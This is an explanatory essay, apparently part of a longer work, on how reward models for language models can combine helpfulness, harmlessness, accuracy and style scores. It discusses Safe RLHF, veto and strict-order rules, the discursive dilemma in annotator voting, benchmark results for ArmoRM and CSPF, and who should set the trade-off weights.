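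Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. The rise in human evaluators' ratings implies that they would prefer the final model to the original about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. After the first round, the researchers also added prompts from their own attacks on the model, so the limit doesn't account for all of the improvement.

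In a more informative comparison, the researchers tested the adjustable λ against seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ in GPT-4's evaluations.

The same study also compared separate labels with a single overall label for the same replies. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 per cent of overall ones. Training on the overall labels made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on the separate labels did. This supports asking separate questions, though the two versions also differed in how they combined the answers.

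Later projects have tried to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the trained model will stay within it, and adds a statistical test to make a failure unlikely. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs to keep a good average from hiding bad replies.

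### A veto or a strict order

Under a veto, a reply with a serious factual error loses, no matter how high its other scores are. If the nurses' threshold is 5, B loses. Under a strict order, the developer compares accuracy first and uses decency and style only to break ties. The two rules give the same result for the wrong dose but different results for the syrup.

| Rule | B has the dose wrong (accuracy 4) | B has the flavour wrong (accuracy 8) |
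|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | B, by 7.0 to 6.3 | B, by 8.3 to 6.3 |
| Half the weight on accuracy | A, by 7.0 to 6.25 | B, by 8.25 to 7.0 |
| Weights for a medical prompt | A, by 7.4 to 5.8 | B, by 8.2 to 7.4 |
| Average cost of at most 4 | B, 60% of the time | B, always |
| Veto below 5, then equal weights | A | B |
| Strict order, accuracy first | A | A |

The strict order, which puts accuracy first, rejects a kind and clear reply because of a slip about flavouring. Exact ties in accuracy are rare, so decency and style would hardly ever matter. Treating small gaps as ties can make the preferences circular. Suppose gaps of less than one point count as ties, and three replies have accuracy scores of 9, 8.4 and 7.8 and style scores of 3, 5 and 7. The second beats the first on style, the third beats the second on style, and the first beats the third on accuracy. No reward can reproduce this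 circle, because a reward gives each reply a single number. Sorting errors into bands, such as "none", "minor" and "serious", avoids the circle.

If a band or veto has its cutoff between 4 and 5, however, a nurse who hesitates between those scores decides the whole case, whereas in a weighted sum her choice would change the total only slightly. And if every reply a model writes early in training fails the veto, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about which were less dangerous.

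A strict order works well when the qualities seldom conflict. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used one to train AI judges. A judge receives a reward of 0 for the wrong choice, however good its critique. For the right choice it receives 1, plus a smaller bonus if its critique matches a human's. The researchers had found that wrong choices nearly always came with flawed critiques, so few good critiques went unrewarded. Accuracy and warmth conflict more often, so a strict order would suit them less well.

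### When votes on the parts contradict the vote on the whole

These rules apply to existing scores, but a developer often has to merge several people's answers to get those scores. Suppose three annotators each accept a reply only if it is accurate and morally sound.

| Annotator | Accurate? | Morally sound? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
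| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of annotators finds the reply accurate and a majority finds it sound, yet a majority rejects it. The majority's answers contradict each other even though each annotator is consistent. List and Pettit (2002) discuss this "discursive dilemma", which legal scholars first noticed in courts, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. A court should find someone liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the person broke it. Three judges can split on those questions in the same way.

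More criteria can make the conflict worse. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All three reject the plan, each for a different reason, but a majority accepts each premise in its favour. Similarly, a reply could pass separate votes on accuracy, decency and clarity even if all three annotators would reject it overall. Averaging beliefs and values separately could also overturn Maya and Ruth's unanimous choice, but this conflict can arise without measuring probabilities or strengths of feeling.

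List and Pettit proved that no voting method can accept every combination of consistent judgements, treat annotators equally, decide each question by the same rule using only the answers to that question, and always give a consistent result. A developer has to give up one of these. Voting only on the parts and deriving the verdict from them ignores the annotators' own verdicts, while voting only on the whole leaves the parts undecided.

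List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that this conflict can't arise if the annotators can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. Annotators who differed only in general strictness would meet this condition. But someone who is strict about medicine may be relaxed about morals, so developers can't assume that their annotators will meet it.

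Whether to vote on the parts or the whole depends partly on which mistakes matter. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two methods using Condorcet's jury theorem. They found that voting on the parts is clearly better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, voting on the parts is still usually better, but voting on the whole is sometimes better.

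The table gives the chance that a group of three annotators reaches the right verdict, assuming each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time on each question and all their mistakes are independent.

| The reply is | Voting on the parts | Voting on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and sound | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| At fault in one respect | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| At fault in both respects | 98.9% | 99.5% |

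Voting on the whole reply is harsher than voting on each fault separately, because an annotator rejects a reply if she sees either fault. It rejects more good replies and passes fewer bad ones. If the bad replies each have one fault, voting on the whole is right more often only when fewer than one reply in five is good. But if half are good, voting on the whole is safer when passing a bad reply is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which could easily be true of medical advice.

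In training data, the reasons for a verdict need to be right too. Annotators might reject a reply that gives the wrong dose because they mistake a harmless phrase in it for rudeness. Their verdict is correct, but a model trained on their reasons would learn to avoid the phrase and keep the wrong dose. Developers can also use votes on the parts to find what to fix, whereas the majority that rejected the reply in the first table did not agree on any one fault.

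The calculation assumes that both questions have correct answers, as does *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), a later philosophical study of the same two voting methods. If moral soundness depends on what people accept, the moral question has no correct answer independent of their views. That strengthens the case for voting on the reply as a whole, at least when the annotators represent the public, because a developer who approved the reply would be giving them a result that most of them had rejected.

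Keeping percentages instead of majorities reduces the conflict. Two thirds of the annotators find the reply accurate and two thirds find it sound, so a developer who multiplied the figures would estimate that 44 per cent accept it. The true figure is 33 per cent, but both figures are below half. Under Coyne's scheme, different people judge each part and nobody judges the whole, so a conflict could go unnoticed. Asking some annotators for overall verdicts on a sample of replies would reveal it.

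### Tests of models with several scores

ArmoRM did well when it appeared, scoring 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies, against 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size. It gained most on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1), and did slightly worse on easy conversations. However, ArmoRM also had extra training data and the correction for length, and its developers reported no version with fixed weights, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

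In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models learn about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict human ratings of a quality from the model's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the reward model has kept information about that quality, but may not use that information in its score.

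No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. In the harder version of the test, which had three possible ratings, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B led on harmlessness (87.3 per cent) and correctness (51.5 per cent). Tulu-2-DPO-13B led on complexity and verbosity but scored only 70.1 per cent on harmlessness and 43.8 per cent on correctness. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data covers some qualities poorly, or that current training methods don't balance them well.

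Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each test had only about 1,000 replies. In the easier version, five models also scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers were just predicting the most common rating. The low correctness scores are more worrying than the lack of an overall winner, because they suggest that reward models keep much less usable information about factual quality than about harm.

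Language models did better on a quality when they were trained with reward models that did better on it, with correlations above 0.8 for all six qualities. But the researchers varied only the amount of training data and which of two base models they used, so more data may have improved all six at once. In another experiment, they ignored rewards for replies that resembled none of their known examples of these qualities. The trained model's win rate rose from 57.3 to 62.5 per cent, while ignoring the same number of rewards at random lowered it to 54.3. Rewards may therefore be less reliable when they are based on unfamiliar features of a reply.

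Many qualities, such as warmth or the style of a story, have no exact test. To judge these, *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing reward models, including ArmoRM. It keeps the models frozen and uses people's votes on LMArena to train a network that merges the models' internal numbers before those numbers become final scores. The table shows how often several methods agreed with people's choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The second column uses a separate set of human preferences.

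| Method | LMArena | Separate preferences |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| Skywork-V2 alone | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of the three models' scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Skywork-V2, adapted using LMArena votes | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| Combined internal numbers (CSPF) | 68.0% | 61.7% |

ArmoRM, which had nearly topped RewardBench two years earlier, did little better than guessing here. Averaging the three models' scores was worse than using the best model alone, so adding more scores does not necessarily make a better reward. The combined model came first, but most of its gain on LMArena came from learning from the site's votes. Combining models added 1.2 points on LMArena and 0.5 on the separate preferences.

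Each model's influence varied from reply to reply, so this method can respond to more than the prompt. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it recovers the criteria people use, and a developer couldn't inspect it to find the weight on accuracy. Using four or more reward models made the results worse. The researchers did not use CSPF to train a language model, so the evidence for Safe RLHF is stronger in that respect.

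### Who should set the weights

Coyne suggests treating the choice of weights like any other annotation question, by asking whether designers, evidence or a representative public should settle it. If the designers settle it, it is clear who is responsible, and they can test a weight before release and change it when it fails. They usually also fix a limit in advance, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes. But a few employees then decide trade-offs for millions of people, and they may base those decisions on convenience, as OpenAI's researchers did with InstructGPT.

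Fitting the weights to overall labels, as ArmoRM's developers did, relies on revealed preference. Annotators' choices reflect how they balance accuracy against kindness in particular cases, but also which errors they missed. A developer could reduce this problem by telling annotators what the nurses found before asking them to choose. If an annotator still preferred B after learning that its dose was wrong, her choice would be evidence of her values. The fitted weights would depend less on annotators' medical knowledge, though a polished layout could still sway them.

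Users know best whether they want a warm reply or a short one. Wang and Xiong's team wanted reward models whose weights people could adjust, for example by removing any credit for length. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes, without changing its parameters. This could reduce the computing needed for individual settings. But a parent who lowers the weight on accuracy may not realise what she is giving up, and her daughter and her daughter's classmates share the risk without having chosen it.

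A representative public has the best claim to decide trade-offs that affect other people. Coyne suggests asking annotators, as representatives of their community, "how would you weigh the importance of helpfulness and harmfulness?" But few people could answer with a number, and a number would mean little to them unless they knew the scale.

Taking the median of panel members' answers can produce weights that nobody proposed. Suppose three members weigh three qualities, each giving 0.6 to a different quality and 0.2 to the other two. The median for every quality is 0.2, so the weights add up to only 0.6, and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes them equal. A panel would do better to vote on limits, such as how many wrong doses in 10,000 replies would be acceptable in exchange for fewer refusals.

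Different groups could also share the work. A public panel could set limits on harm to others, nurses could define a serious medical error, and the company could fit the remaining weights to well-informed choices. Users could adjust the style within those limits. Someone would still have to decide what counts as style, because a user who switches off "hedging" to get a more confident tone might also lose the warning that a dose is uncertain.
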